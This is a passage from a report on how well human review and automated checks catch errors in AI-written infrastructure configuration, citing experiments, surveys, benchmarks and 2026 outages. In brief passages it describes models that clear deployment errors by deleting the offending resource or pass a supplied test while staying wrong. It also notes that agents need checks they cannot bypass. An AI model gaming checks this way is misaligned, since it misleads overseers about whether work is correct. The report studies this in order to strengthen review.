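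*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a still older study in which Huang and colleagues had 37 students review pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted those with the machine label slightly less often, which suggests mild distrust. The machine was an automated repair tool from before language models. The paper describes the evidence on labels as mixed.

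None of these experiments used configuration, and a label effect would not show whether reviewers catch mistakes, which is what matters most to someone who runs a review. An experiment that compares labels would detect the prejudice of a reviewer who refuses everything labelled "AI", but it would find no label effect in a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. Detecting the second reviewer's failure requires comparing responses to correct and incorrect changes.

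The complexity result is closer to a failure to check, but reviewers may have either stopped reading when the code became difficult or read all of it and misunderstood. More time might help those who stopped reading, whereas those who misunderstood need a clearer explanation of what the change does.

Reviewers' own descriptions of how they review are a poor guide to what they will catch. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% of 239 practitioners said they require more evidence for AI-authored changes, but people in the eye-tracking experiment also believed they were reading more closely.

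### Automation bias

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the gauges were always right.

When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. The researchers call these misses errors of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, in which they followed its recommendation although the gauges contradicted it.

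A configuration reviewer who doesn't look for problems because technical validation has passed commits an error of omission. Accepting a faulty policy because an AI proposed it, despite being able to see the request, would be an error of commission.

The flight experiment had a comparison group that did the same task with no aid. Few experiments on code review have one. In the test with 385 people, everyone received a suggestion from either a human or an AI, so the results can't show whether people check less with a suggestion than without one. The complexity effect is consistent with people checking less, and the researchers had predicted it for that reason, but confusion alone would produce the same pattern. Experiments that give an AI's comments to only some reviewers come closer to the flight experiment's design.

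Khojah and colleagues cite some indirect evidence from an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when the change was labelled as machine-made. A participant in Khojah and colleagues' own study described glancing at AI code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise relying on the test cases. This can be reasonable for program code, because good tests check behaviour. In configuration review, however, the most prominent automated result is often technical validation, which every intent error passes.

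Writers on this subject often cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues as evidence of over-reliance on AI. As Rahman and colleagues summarise it, 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks, and those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code while feeling more confident about its security. Participants did not review changes submitted by someone else, so the experiment does not measure how often reviewers catch errors. It does suggest that the person who prompted the AI may be a poor first reviewer of the result.

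### Rare errors

Most experiments contain far more errors than a real review queue does, and that alone may inflate their hit rates. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to airport luggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people gave up sooner because the answer was nearly always "no". Wolfe's group later attributed most of the extra misses to people wanting more evidence before they said "yes".

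Signal detection theory predicts such a shift even in a reader who never gets bored, since the best threshold *β\** rises as wrong changes become rarer. For a reader with a given *d′*, the standard bell-curve model yields both rates:

$$H = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} - \frac{\ln \beta^*}{d'}\right) \qquad FA = \Phi\left(-\frac{d'}{2} - \frac{\ln \beta^*}{d'}\right)$$

Here Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a rate. The next table applies the formulas to a capable reader with a *d′* of 2, assuming a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

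| Share of changes that are wrong | Best threshold *β\** | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 25% | 3 | 67% | 6% |
| 10% | 9 | 46% | 2% |
| 2% | 49 | 17% | 0.2% |

The reader's ability is the same in every row. Someone who tested this reader on a set in which half the changes were wrong would measure a hit rate of 84%, and might expect the same rate in a queue where 2% are wrong. The hit rate there could be 17%, and the reader would still be doing the job well by the stated costs. With a *d′* of 0.6, roughly the score of the programmers who judged assertions, the best policy in the last row is to approve almost everything.

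Treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad is unrealistic for an access policy. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the capable reader's hit rate in a 2% queue returns to 84%. But in 1,000 changes this reader would wrongly flag about 155 correct ones to catch about 17 wrong ones, and colleagues waiting for approval will object to the 155. The reviewer learns from these objections to raise the threshold for flagging a change, while nobody complains when an overly broad permission is approved.

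No one has tested whether rarity has this effect on code reviewers. An experiment would have to give people long series of changes with different shares of errors. Participants in the security tests described here reviewed only one change, and those in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* reviewed four files, all with faults. People can't learn from so few examples that errors are rare, although they may bring that expectation from their jobs.

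Searching a picture takes seconds and the target is either visible or not, whereas someone reviewing a policy can look up documentation or ask a colleague. This might make the drop smaller. However, reviewers who approve a wrong change often never find out, so little corrects a habit of approving.

Some kinds of error are also rarer than others. Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. Reviewers there may deal with naming and structure all day and see an access problem once in several weeks. Given that rarity, it makes sense that asking people to focus on security helps a lot, because the request makes a rare kind of fault seem likely.

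### Adjusting the numbers for configuration

Some of these findings should carry over to configuration. Familiarity with a bad pattern and specific instructions should both help people review any kind of text. For example, a reviewer could be asked "What does this rule cover that the request doesn't mention?", although nobody has tested that question on access policies.

The effect of complexity probably carries over to configuration too, but the length or apparent difficulty of the text is a poor guide to how complex it is to review. The three-line Acme policy is hard to review because of things outside the diff, so a tool that warned reviewers only about long or deeply nested files would mark it as easy.

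The hit rates probably don't carry over, and they are more likely to be too high than too low, partly because programmers can run the code they are judging. Participants in the repair experiment often printed intermediate values and reran the program, but reviewers of the Acme policy would learn nothing from running the reporting job.

A larger reason is that the experimenters deliberately showed reviewers everything they needed. Braz and colleagues (2021) made sure the changed code was enough to detect each vulnerability and see how someone could exploit it. Khojah and colleagues removed code that depended on other files. These choices suit an experiment because they exclude other explanations, but they also exclude errors that depend on what already exists elsewhere. Nekrasov and colleagues attribute 47.6% of the intent errors in their Terraform files to failures of contextual reasoning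 by the model. A reviewer with the same request and no more context may make the same mistakes.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, observes that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface concealed the evidence needed for a judgment. A forecast for configuration should therefore estimate separately whether the cue is available and whether a reader who has it will notice:

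$$H = A \times D$$

*A* is the share of wrong changes whose cue is visible to the reviewer, and *D* is the share of those that the reviewer flags. Experiments on code provide estimates of *D*, and about 50% is a fair starting value for a fault without a familiar pattern. The value should be lower for complex changes and perhaps for queues with few errors, and higher if reviewers have been told what to look for. The formula leaves out wrong changes that reviewers flag by luck, so it slightly understates the total.

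No experiment provides a value for *A*, so this example assumes that the cue is available for 60% of wrong changes. Reviewers would then catch 30% of all wrong changes (0.6 × 0.5). Of the 94 wrong but valid files that GPT-4o produced with the help of documentation, they would catch about 28 and approve about 66.

The split also helps compare remedies. If training raised *D* from 50% to 60%, reviewers would catch about 34 of the 94 files. If better information raised *A* from 60% to 90% while *D* stayed at 50%, they would catch about 42. An organisation can replace the invented 60% for *A* with its own figure by checking configuration errors it discovered late to see whether anything in the original pull requests would have revealed them.

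## Finding out how much review AI-written changes receive

The estimate that reviewers would catch 30% of wrong changes assumes that someone reads every change. If people read only some of them, the estimate needs a third factor:

$$H = R \times A \times D$$

*R* is the share of wrong changes that a person reads. As before, *A* accounts for whether the cue is visible and *D* for whether the reader flags the change. If people read only half of the 94 wrong Terraform files in the earlier example, they would catch about 14 of them instead of 28.

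Surveys of reviewers and records of pull requests suggest very different values of *R*. Nearly all of this evidence is about program code, and the only figures for infrastructure come from a vendor's survey.

### What reviewers say they do

Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 practitioners matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Most (64.9%) said they initially trusted the AI-authored ones less, while 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-authored ones more. The researchers also asked what they would do if part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in the time available. 19.4% said they would block the change until someone resolved the doubt if a person had written it, compared with 43.9% if an AI had. The share who would approve the change and note the doubt was 19.8% for a person's change and 5.5% for an AI's.

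The practitioners' most common reason to approve human-written changes was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%). For AI-written changes, 55.2% wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves, which usually takes longer than checking a test result.

These are self-reports of behaviour, and the questionnaire may have exaggerated the contrast. The question about human-written changes always came first, with the AI version on the same page, so respondents could easily see what was being compared.

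*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers from what are evidently the same 239 people, so the two papers amount to one survey. Since AI-authored pull requests became common, 77.8% had seen an increase in the number they needed to review. Before starting a review, 66.5% wanted the automated tests to pass, and 56.9% wanted a clear description. Almost two-thirds would postpone or skip an AI-authored pull request with a vague description, and 51.0% would do so with a very large, undivided one. Only 8.4% said they tried to review everything fairly regardless of such problems.

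These conditions save time, but they offer little protection against intent errors in configuration. The Acme policy passed technical validation, came with a clear request and was three lines long.

Reviewers may also assume that whoever submitted the change has already read it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) asked 116 developers in Bangladesh how they treat code they generate with AI. A quarter read every line thoroughly before running it, 44.8% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it immediately. About one in ten developers with up to seven years of programming experience read the code thoroughly, compared with about half of those with eight or more. Of all respondents, 99.1% had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

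Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build an application with AI. Some never read the source and checked the application only by running it. One doubted some of the output but accepted it because discarding it would waste the money already spent generating it. A survey respondent described merging a change after a skim because the model's summary was so confident that the change handled the edge cases. If the submitter skims a change and the reviewer trusts the submitter, nobody may have read it properly.

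### Review in public repositories

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. They counted who had left a visible review:

| Who left a visible review | Share of AI-generated pull requests |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% |
| AI agents only | 22.7% |
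| People and AI agents | 12.0% |
| People only | 3.9% |

People visibly took part in reviewing 15.9% of all these pull requests, if those without comments count as unreviewed. Duma and colleagues counted them that way because they could not distinguish a careful reading that ended in silent approval from no reading at all. The share that someone read is therefore probably higher.

A human comment doesn't prove that the commenter examined the change. Of the 11,118 human comments, 28.4% told an AI agent to do something, such as fix a failing check, and 7.1% were commands or messages related to other automated tools. The remaining 64.5% included both detailed criticism and comments like "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"). The researchers tried to separate substantive comments from routine ones but gave up because the two overlapped too much.

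They also compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests in the same repositories. People visibly took part in 30.1% of the AI-generated ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Much greater caution about AI would probably have produced a larger gap, although the researchers did not adjust for the size or complexity of the changes. Instructions to AI agents made up 25.9% of human comments on AI-generated changes, against 1.6% on human-written ones, so some of what looks like review was people directing the agents.

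### Review at a company that doubled its output

Private companies can require review, which volunteer projects often can't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored.

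The company reached its target after ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
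| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

Among the pull requests that people reviewed, the share approved without comment rose from about 56% to about 70%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Late in the study, the company also began letting an AI review and automatically approve some changes.

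*R* depends heavily on whether people read the changes they approved without comment. Suppose the company's final figures applied to the 94 wrong Terraform files. If people had read everything they approved, *R* would be 68% and they would catch about 19 of the files. If they had read only the changes they commented on, *R* would be 21% and they would catch about 6.

The decline affected human-written changes too. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments. All the pull requests drew on the same reviewers' time.

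### Whether more faults got through

Less review should let more faults through, unless the reviews that disappeared were catching very little. He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. They also tested whether developers had to repair their AI-authored changes more often than their other changes.

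For each pull request merged after the mandate, the researchers checked whether its author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. Bug fixes were 5.3 percentage points more common after an AI-authored change. But people who use AI heavily may open more pull requests of every kind, so the researchers also counted new features as a placebo, since faults in the earlier change should not affect them. New features were 4.8 points more common. The researchers estimate the remaining difference at 0.3 points (simple subtraction gives 0.5), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.78).

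This result is reassuring about AI authorship but provides little evidence about the effect of losing human review. The test compares AI-authored changes with others from the same months, when both received the same reduced review. If reduced review let more faults through in both, the difference between them could still be zero. To detect that effect, the researchers would have to compare changes that received full human review with similar changes that did not, and search both groups for faults.

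The test is also too imprecise to detect a small increase. A p-value of 0.78 for a difference of 0.3 points implies a margin of error of about 2 points in either direction. In a queue where 2% of changes are wrong, the number of faults could double and the increase would still be within that margin. Authors opened a bug fix within a week of 45.5% of all pull requests, and the researchers couldn't link a fix to the change that made it necessary because they had no data on which files each fix changed.

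A count of follow-up fixes would miss many faults. It leaves out repairs by colleagues and anything that took longer than two weeks, the limit in the longest version of the test. A team using this count would record the Acme policy as a success because the reporting job works.

He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the same company reached in April 2026, a developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before but 2.6 times as many bug fixes. Developers may have used the extra capacity to fix old faults, or they may have been fixing new ones. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, which might have shown which explanation was right.

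### Review of AI-written infrastructure

Spacelift, which sells a platform for managing infrastructure as code, commissioned a survey of 406 IT decision makers at North American organisations with more than 250 employees. Of these, 33% said their infrastructure teams would apply AI-generated HCL, the language of Terraform files, to production without review. Another 43% said their teams do only a minimal review.

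These numbers are alarming, but they don't give a value for *R*. Spacelift sells tools for controlling such changes, so it benefits when the problem looks serious. Decision makers may not know what their engineers do, and "would apply" describes willingness rather than how often it has happened. "Minimal review" could mean a glance at the diff or a short but careful look at the plan.

Code that skips human review can still go through automated checks. The organisations Spacelift rates as most mature were more likely to generate infrastructure code with AI than those it rates as most exposed (86% against 69%), but they ran that code through automated validation and policy checks.

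Only 15% of survey respondents said their organisation tracks how much AI-generated infrastructure code passes through its systems, and 20% said it tracks the error rate of AI-generated changes. Yet 86% were confident in their organisation's ability to govern AI, though few of them could have based that confidence on their organisation's own records.

### How cautious reviewers can produce thin review

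A reviewer with five hours a week for 20 changes can spend 15 minutes on each. If AI doubles the number to 40, the reviewer can spend seven and a half minutes on each, or keep spending 15 minutes on half of them and approve the rest unread. In the second case, the reviewer can truthfully report examining AI-written changes closely, even though *R* has fallen to 50%. The company's figures fit this pattern, since the median reviewer commented on as many changes as before and silently approved about twice as many.

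The survey question about remaining doubt also applies to reviewers who already have doubts. A reviewer who skims a change may have none, especially if the code is complex, since people accept more wrong revisions of complex code. A strict rule for handling doubts therefore has no effect on changes that nobody reads closely.

People do seem to become cautious once they engage with a change. One sign is the extra comments on AI-authored pull requests at the company. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

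Reviewers may also save their attention for changes that look risky. In the survey, 73.6% said they would likely accept an AI-written cleanup without further explanation if the tests passed, but only 5.4% said the same about security-sensitive code. If reviewers can tell which changes are risky, a low overall reading rate may do limited harm, because *R* counts only wrong changes. Risky changes are difficult to recognize in configuration, because a one-character edit to an access rule can look like a cleanup.

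The remedy depends on which explanation applies. A team with too many changes to review needs fewer or smaller changes, or more reviewers, while a team whose reviewers choose the wrong changes to read needs a better way to identify risk. The surveys can't show which problem a particular team has, but the team's own records can help.

### Figures a team should collect

The team should remove automated accounts from the data before counting reviews. At the company He and colleagues studied, bots produced about 38% of review entries and about half of all comments, so a simple count of reviews would have hidden much of the decline. Medians are safer than averages, because a few very busy reviewers distorted the company's averages. The team should report configuration separately from program code, and give access rules their own row because mistakes in them often cause no visible failure.

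| Figure | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share read | Changes that a person opened and examined, divided by all changes applied | An approval doesn't prove that anyone read the change, so the team should ask reviewers about a random sample |
| Minutes per change | Time that the reviewer had the diff or plan open | Time from first review to merge includes waiting |
| Size of change | Lines changed, plus the number of resources in the plan | A short edit can affect many resources |
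| Approvals without comment | Silent human approvals divided by all human approvals | A correct change may need no comment |

Elapsed time can be a misleading measure of how closely reviewers read a change. At the company, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. Reviewers may have read them more closely, or the pull requests may have waited in longer review queues.

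The figures are most useful together. If silent approvals increase while minutes per change stay the same, the drafts may have improved. If silent approvals and the size of changes both increase while minutes per change fall, reviewers are probably reading less of each change.

Suppose a team applies 200 configuration changes in a month. People approve 150 of them, 105 without comment, and the review tool's log shows that reviewers had 60 of those open for less than 30 seconds. If that is too short to read a change, people read at most 90 of the 200 changes, or 45%. If wrong changes are as likely to be read as correct ones, and the earlier values of 60% for *A* and 50% for *D* apply, the reviewers catch at most 13.5% of the team's wrong changes.

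## Choosing automated checks for each kind of error

An automated check can run on every change, including those no reviewer reads. The errors it can catch depend on what it compares the configuration with, such as a grammar, a list of valid settings or a written statement of what the configuration is meant to do.

The checks range from ones that take seconds to staged rollout, which exposes real users to the change. Apart from a few outages, all the evidence here concerns configuration, most of which AI models wrote.

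### Four checks that the Acme policy passes

A parser checks a file against the grammar of its language and rejects errors such as a missing bracket. It raises almost no false alarms, because Terraform can't use a file that doesn't parse. But models rarely make such mistakes. In the test by Nekrasov and colleagues, only 12 of GPT-4o's 774 errors broke basic rules of syntax or format.

Style checkers are less reliable. About 6% of the errors Zhang and colleagues recorded were false alarms. The style checker yamllint, which they ran before their other tests, produced 2.9% of all errors by flagging spaces inside brackets, which the YAML file format allows. The next check produced another 3.1% by flagging a text-substitution function with nothing to substitute, which is harmless.

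Schema validation checks each resource type and setting against the provider's list. A model that sees the error messages can usually fix the errors this check finds. On the Terraform tasks in IaC-Eval, Claude 3.5 produced valid files for 79.7% of the tasks on the first attempt and for all of them within seven attempts. But the check accepts any resource that exists, even if it is wrong for the job. It also flags valid settings that the provider added after the check's list was last updated.

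General security scanners look for known bad settings. When Zhang and colleagues ran one of them, Checkov, on AI-written templates, 75.3% of the individual rule checks passed, but only 8.4% of the templates passed every rule that applied to them. A gap this large can arise because breaking any one rule is enough for a template to fail. For example, a template subject to nine independent rules, each with a 75.3% chance of passing, would pass all nine about 8% of the time.

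A scanner that blocks every change with a finding would therefore block nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many findings mattered, but their other results allow a rough estimate. About 25.2% of the templates they tested for intent did what the request asked. If that share also holds for the templates Checkov had rules for, Checkov flagged at least 67% of the correct ones, even if every template that passed was correct. Those flags would be false alarms in a test of whether a configuration does what someone asked, but many may still be good security advice. A team can block changes on a short list of serious findings, such as public storage, and show the others as comments.

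Scanner rules for permissions usually flag a bare asterisk, which stands for every action or every resource. The Acme policy specifies one read action and the beginning of a bucket's name, so it would probably pass. A team could add a rule against any asterisk in a bucket name, but that would also block legitimate patterns that cover several buckets.

A Terraform plan compares the configuration with what already exists and shows variables without values and changes that would delete something. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the change, such as a missing file or expired credentials. Acme's plan shows no errors, because Terraform doesn't determine who could read which files.

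### A rule written for the request

Policy as code can express what a single access request should and shouldn't allow. At Acme, the engineer who asked for the access could list a few reads that the reporting job might attempt and say whether each should be allowed. A tool can then check the policy against each read without fetching any files.

| The reporting job asks to read | Right answer | Answer under the faulty policy |
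|---|---|---|
| `acme-reports/june.csv` | Allow | Allow |
| `acme-invoices/june.csv` | Refuse | Refuse |
| `acme-reports-payroll/june.csv` | Refuse | Allow |

The request for the payroll file reveals the policy's error, which every simpler check missed. The request for the invoice file is a more obvious test, but it doesn't reveal the error because `acme-invoices` doesn't begin with `acme-reports`. A good test of what a policy should refuse is a request that differs only slightly from one it should allow.

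With an exact rule, the team doesn't have to think of the right bucket to test. For example, a rule requiring that the policy's only resource be `arn:aws:s3:::acme-reports/*` would reject the extra asterisk even if nobody on the team had heard of the payroll bucket.

Exact rules also raise more false alarms. A check that reads the Terraform file will reject a bucket reference that uses a variable, even though Terraform would fill in the same ARN. Checking the plan instead avoids most of these false alarms, because Terraform has already filled in the values it knows.

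### Proving a property for every possible request

Test requests cover only the cases that someone thought of. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, can cover all of them. Zelkova, which AWS built for access policies, translates a policy into formulas that a solver can handle. For Acme, the property to prove is:

$$\text{for every read request } r:\quad \text{Allowed}(r) \Rightarrow \text{bucket}(r) = \text{acme-reports}$$

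In words, the policy lets the reporting job read only files in `acme-reports`. The solver searches for a request that breaks this rule. With the faulty policy, it would find one, perhaps for a file in the bucket `acme-reports0`, because the pattern also matches that name. The bucket doesn't have to exist, so a successful proof also covers buckets that someone creates later.

A policy that allows nothing would also satisfy this property. The team therefore needs a second property requiring that the job can read every file in `acme-reports`, which is the access the engineer asked for.

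A proof also covers only the policies that the solver receives. If a Deny rule for the payroll bucket is in another file, the solver will report access that AWS would refuse, which is a false alarm.

Batfish does similar work for networks. It builds a model from the devices' configuration and works out where packets can go and what the access lists block (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026, in *Aether*). In the six-router test by Politis, a suitable property to check would be that every router can reach every network in the other group. Gemini's configuration would have failed this check because it passed routes in only one direction. Batfish's model doesn't include the amount of traffic, so it can't show that a permitted path will be overloaded.

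Operators can also use such tools to compare a network before and after a change and check that the change has only the expected effects. Cooter (2026), in *Microsoft's Californian outage*, reports that the accidental removal of IP routes from network equipment disrupted Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for five hours in July 2026. A before-and-after comparison can reveal lost routes like these if the change under test includes their removal.

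More realistic network tests are harder to scale. Auge and colleagues rate models such as the one in Batfish as low to medium in fidelity, but these models work for large networks. Emulation has high fidelity and can run real router software on ordinary computers, but it needs much more computing power. A physical copy of the network is the most faithful and the hardest to scale.

### Trial deployment and DPIaC-Eval

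A trial deployment shows whether the provider will create the resources. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, around this check. Its 153 tasks cover 58 AWS services, and each task pairs a request in plain English with a CloudFormation template that deploys successfully.

Six models from 2024 and early 2025 wrote templates for these tasks. Each template went through a format check, a schema check and deployment in an otherwise empty AWS account. When a template failed, the model tried again. After each of the first two failures at a stage, the researchers told the model only which stage the template had failed. After each of the next four, they gave it the full error message.

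| Model | Deployed at first attempt | Deployed within 15 attempts | Matched the request | Passed every applicable Checkov rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 30.2% | 95.5% | 25.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 26.8% | 92.8% | 31.4% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 61.4% | 25.5% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9% | 71.9% | 23.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 55.2% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 72.1% | 23.5% | 7.4% |
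| Average | 24.6% | 74.8% | 25.2% | 8.4% |

Feedback roughly tripled the average deployment rate. Most of the gain came from full error messages, which raised success by 28 to 51 percentage points depending on the model, while naming the failed stage raised it by 5 to 18 points. Models also needed a record of their earlier attempts. Without one, they often reintroduced errors they had already fixed, so Claude 3.5 took more attempts.

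The researchers then added hints from a cloud engineer, such as an instruction to give a network a particular address range. With these hints, every model deployed more than 90% of its templates within 25 attempts. The engineer could consult the correct templates, so a reviewer who had only the request would probably help less.

Successful deployment did not mean that a template met the user's request. For a random sample of 51 tasks, an expert listed the resources and settings that each request required. On average, 58.8% of the models' final templates contained all the required resources, 40.5% had all the required settings, and 25.2% had both. AWS error messages contain no information about requirements that a template omits, and a model can even remove an error by deleting the resource that caused it.

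The 25.2% may be too low, because the requests were often ambiguous and a template could satisfy a request in a way the expert's list didn't include. The models are also old, although newer ones still make intent errors.

Trial deployments can raise false alarms too. When the researchers collected templates for the benchmark from AWS's samples and public repositories, 465 passed the schema check, but only 200 of these passed the deployment test. Common causes of failure included missing networks, parameters without values and references to other templates. Some of the rejected templates had presumably worked in their authors' own accounts.

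Trial deployment in an empty account also misses any error that depends on existing resources. Acme's policy would pass because the payroll bucket wouldn't be there. It would also pass in a full copy of the account, because the reporting job would still work. Trial deployment can catch an omission only if something stops working, and the three applications Grynets and colleagues tested worked without the barriers between their services.

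### Staged rollout and the outages of November 2026

A staged rollout tries a change on a small part of the live system first. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* quotes Microsoft's description of its procedure from a report on a 2020 outage. Changes normally go first to a test group without customer data, then to Microsoft's own staff, and then to customers, in five groups over several days.

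Two outages in November 2026 show why operators need such precautions and how they can fail. Roda writes in *When nobody checks the work* that in both cases a routine change caused a problem that the existing safeguards didn't detect or contain. Neither outage has been linked to AI. The causes were a software defect and incompatible equipment, not intent errors in configuration, but both changes had passed tests beforehand.

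On 12 November, Microsoft's email service and many of its office services failed. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle email traffic. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces the defect to a July update that had passed load tests and run worldwide for more than three months. Those tests had focused on servers with fewer processor cores, where the defect did less harm.

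The defect caused an outage only when three conditions occurred together. Maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from Microsoft's Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to others, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% were unresponsive. Microsoft's usual methods for undoing a change couldn't quickly reverse one that was months old.

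A rollout lasting several days would have exposed this defect only if all three conditions occurred in that time. Operators can create such conditions deliberately, for example by taking some servers out of service at a busy hour while only a small group of users depends on the new version.

The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. L3Harris (2026), which runs the FAA's communications network, found that two types of router were incompatible, despite years of testing. Replacing a copper circuit with fiber made the problem worse, and a flood of messages overwhelmed the network. Chappell (2026), in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, reports the FAA head's testimony that a contractor had triggered the failure while trying to solve a network problem.

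The work involved a single circuit, about as small as a first stage can be. Yet Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the trouble spread to 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centers, and flights didn't resume for almost five hours. A small first stage limits the damage only if it is isolated from the rest of the system. Roda notes that even the FAA's backup communications ran on the same network.

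The safeguards can also fail. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), a notice to users, says that an inadvertent configuration change triggered an Azure outage on 29 October 2025, which lasted nearly nine hours. Microsoft had checks to block faulty deployments, but a software defect let the change bypass them, according to the company's statement, reproduced in Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage*. In the 2020 outage, a defect in the rollout system sent a change to all the groups at once.

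Bilal and colleagues argue that an AI agent that can change a network should face checks it can't bypass. These outages suggest that teams should also test the checks regularly by submitting a harmless configuration that the checks should block.

Staged rollout wouldn't stop the Acme policy, because every stage would look healthy.

### Which check catches which error

The next table matches the checks to the five kinds of intent error. No study has measured every combination, so the entries are inferred from what each check compares. "If written" means someone has put the requirement into a form a program can test.

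| Check | Too broad | Omitted | Wrong object | Outdated | Wrong for this environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | No | No | No | No | No |
| Schema validation | No | Mandatory settings only | No | Warning at most | No |
| General security scanner | Well-known patterns | Standard safeguards | No | Sometimes | No |
| Plan | No | No | No | Warning at most | Some clashes |
| Rule for the request | If written | If written | If written | If written | If the author knows the environment |
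| Solver | If written | Missing access or routes, if written | Wrong bucket or network, if written | No | If it receives the existing rules |
| Trial deployment | No | If something stops working | If something stops working | If the provider has withdrawn it | If the trial copies the environment |
| Staged rollout | No | If something stops working | If something stops working | If the provider has withdrawn it | If something stops working |

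An automated check can catch an omission if it breaks something or if the missing part is a standard safeguard. It can catch other omissions only if someone has written down the intent separately. For example, a configuration without barriers between its services is valid, and some owners want that, so the text alone doesn't show whether the model left the barriers out by mistake.

A check for a wrong object also needs the request in a form that a program can evaluate. GPT-4o, for example, wrote an ordinary MSK cluster in place of a serverless one. That cluster would be right for many other customers and is wrong here only because the request called for a serverless one.

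Writing everything down would take a long time. Grynets and colleagues propose that people specify only what a tool can't reliably work out from the application itself:

$$S_{\min} = S_{\text{required}} - S_{\text{reliably inferred}}$$

A web application's code usually shows which database it uses and which port it listens on, but it may not show whether outsiders should be able to reach the database directly, so someone has to state that.

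Some requirements, such as a ban on public storage, apply to every change, so a team can write them once. Others apply to a single request, such as the rule that the reporting job may read only `acme-reports`. For low-risk changes, writing a test may take more work than dealing with the error it would prevent. Tests are more often worthwhile for access rules, because later checks are unlikely to catch an overly broad permission.

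The timing of the written intent also matters. In the usual process for network changes that Auge and colleagues describe, staff record each change's purpose, assess its likely effects and draw up a test plan. A review board approves all three before anyone develops the change, so the test plan can't copy a mistake from the finished configuration.

### When the check itself is wrong

Tests of intent can contain errors too. Nekrasov and colleagues had to correct 117 (26%) of the 458 intent tests in IaC-Eval, all written as policy as code. Some rejected valid solutions because they required details specific to one solution. The original tests also depended on an undocumented version of OPA.

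The benchmark's reference configurations, which were supposed to be correct, also had problems. Terraform could initialise 89% of them, meaning it could set up the plugins and other files they needed, but only 59% passed the plan stage. The researchers found syntax errors, missing files and deprecated settings. Since a published benchmark contained this many mistakes, a team that writes rules between other tasks should expect to make some too.

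Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when most changes are correct. In a queue of 1,000 changes with 20 wrong ones, a rule that rejects 5% of the correct changes produces 49 false alarms, more than twice the number of wrong changes it could catch. Before a rule starts to block changes, the team can run it on a few hundred old changes that turned out well and count how many it rejects.

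Teams may save time by having the model that wrote a configuration also write its tests, but a model that misread the request can repeat the misreading in the tests, as with Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's system. Suppose an engineer's tests would catch 80 of 100 wrong policies. If 50 of those 100 come from misread requests, and the model's tests repeat every misreading but catch 80% of the rest, they would catch only 40.

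Showing the model an existing test, as Jouini did, creates a similar problem. The test supplies requirements that the request left out, but the model could write a configuration that passes the test and is wrong in a way the test doesn't cover. A team can put the requirements in the prompt and leave out the specific test cases.

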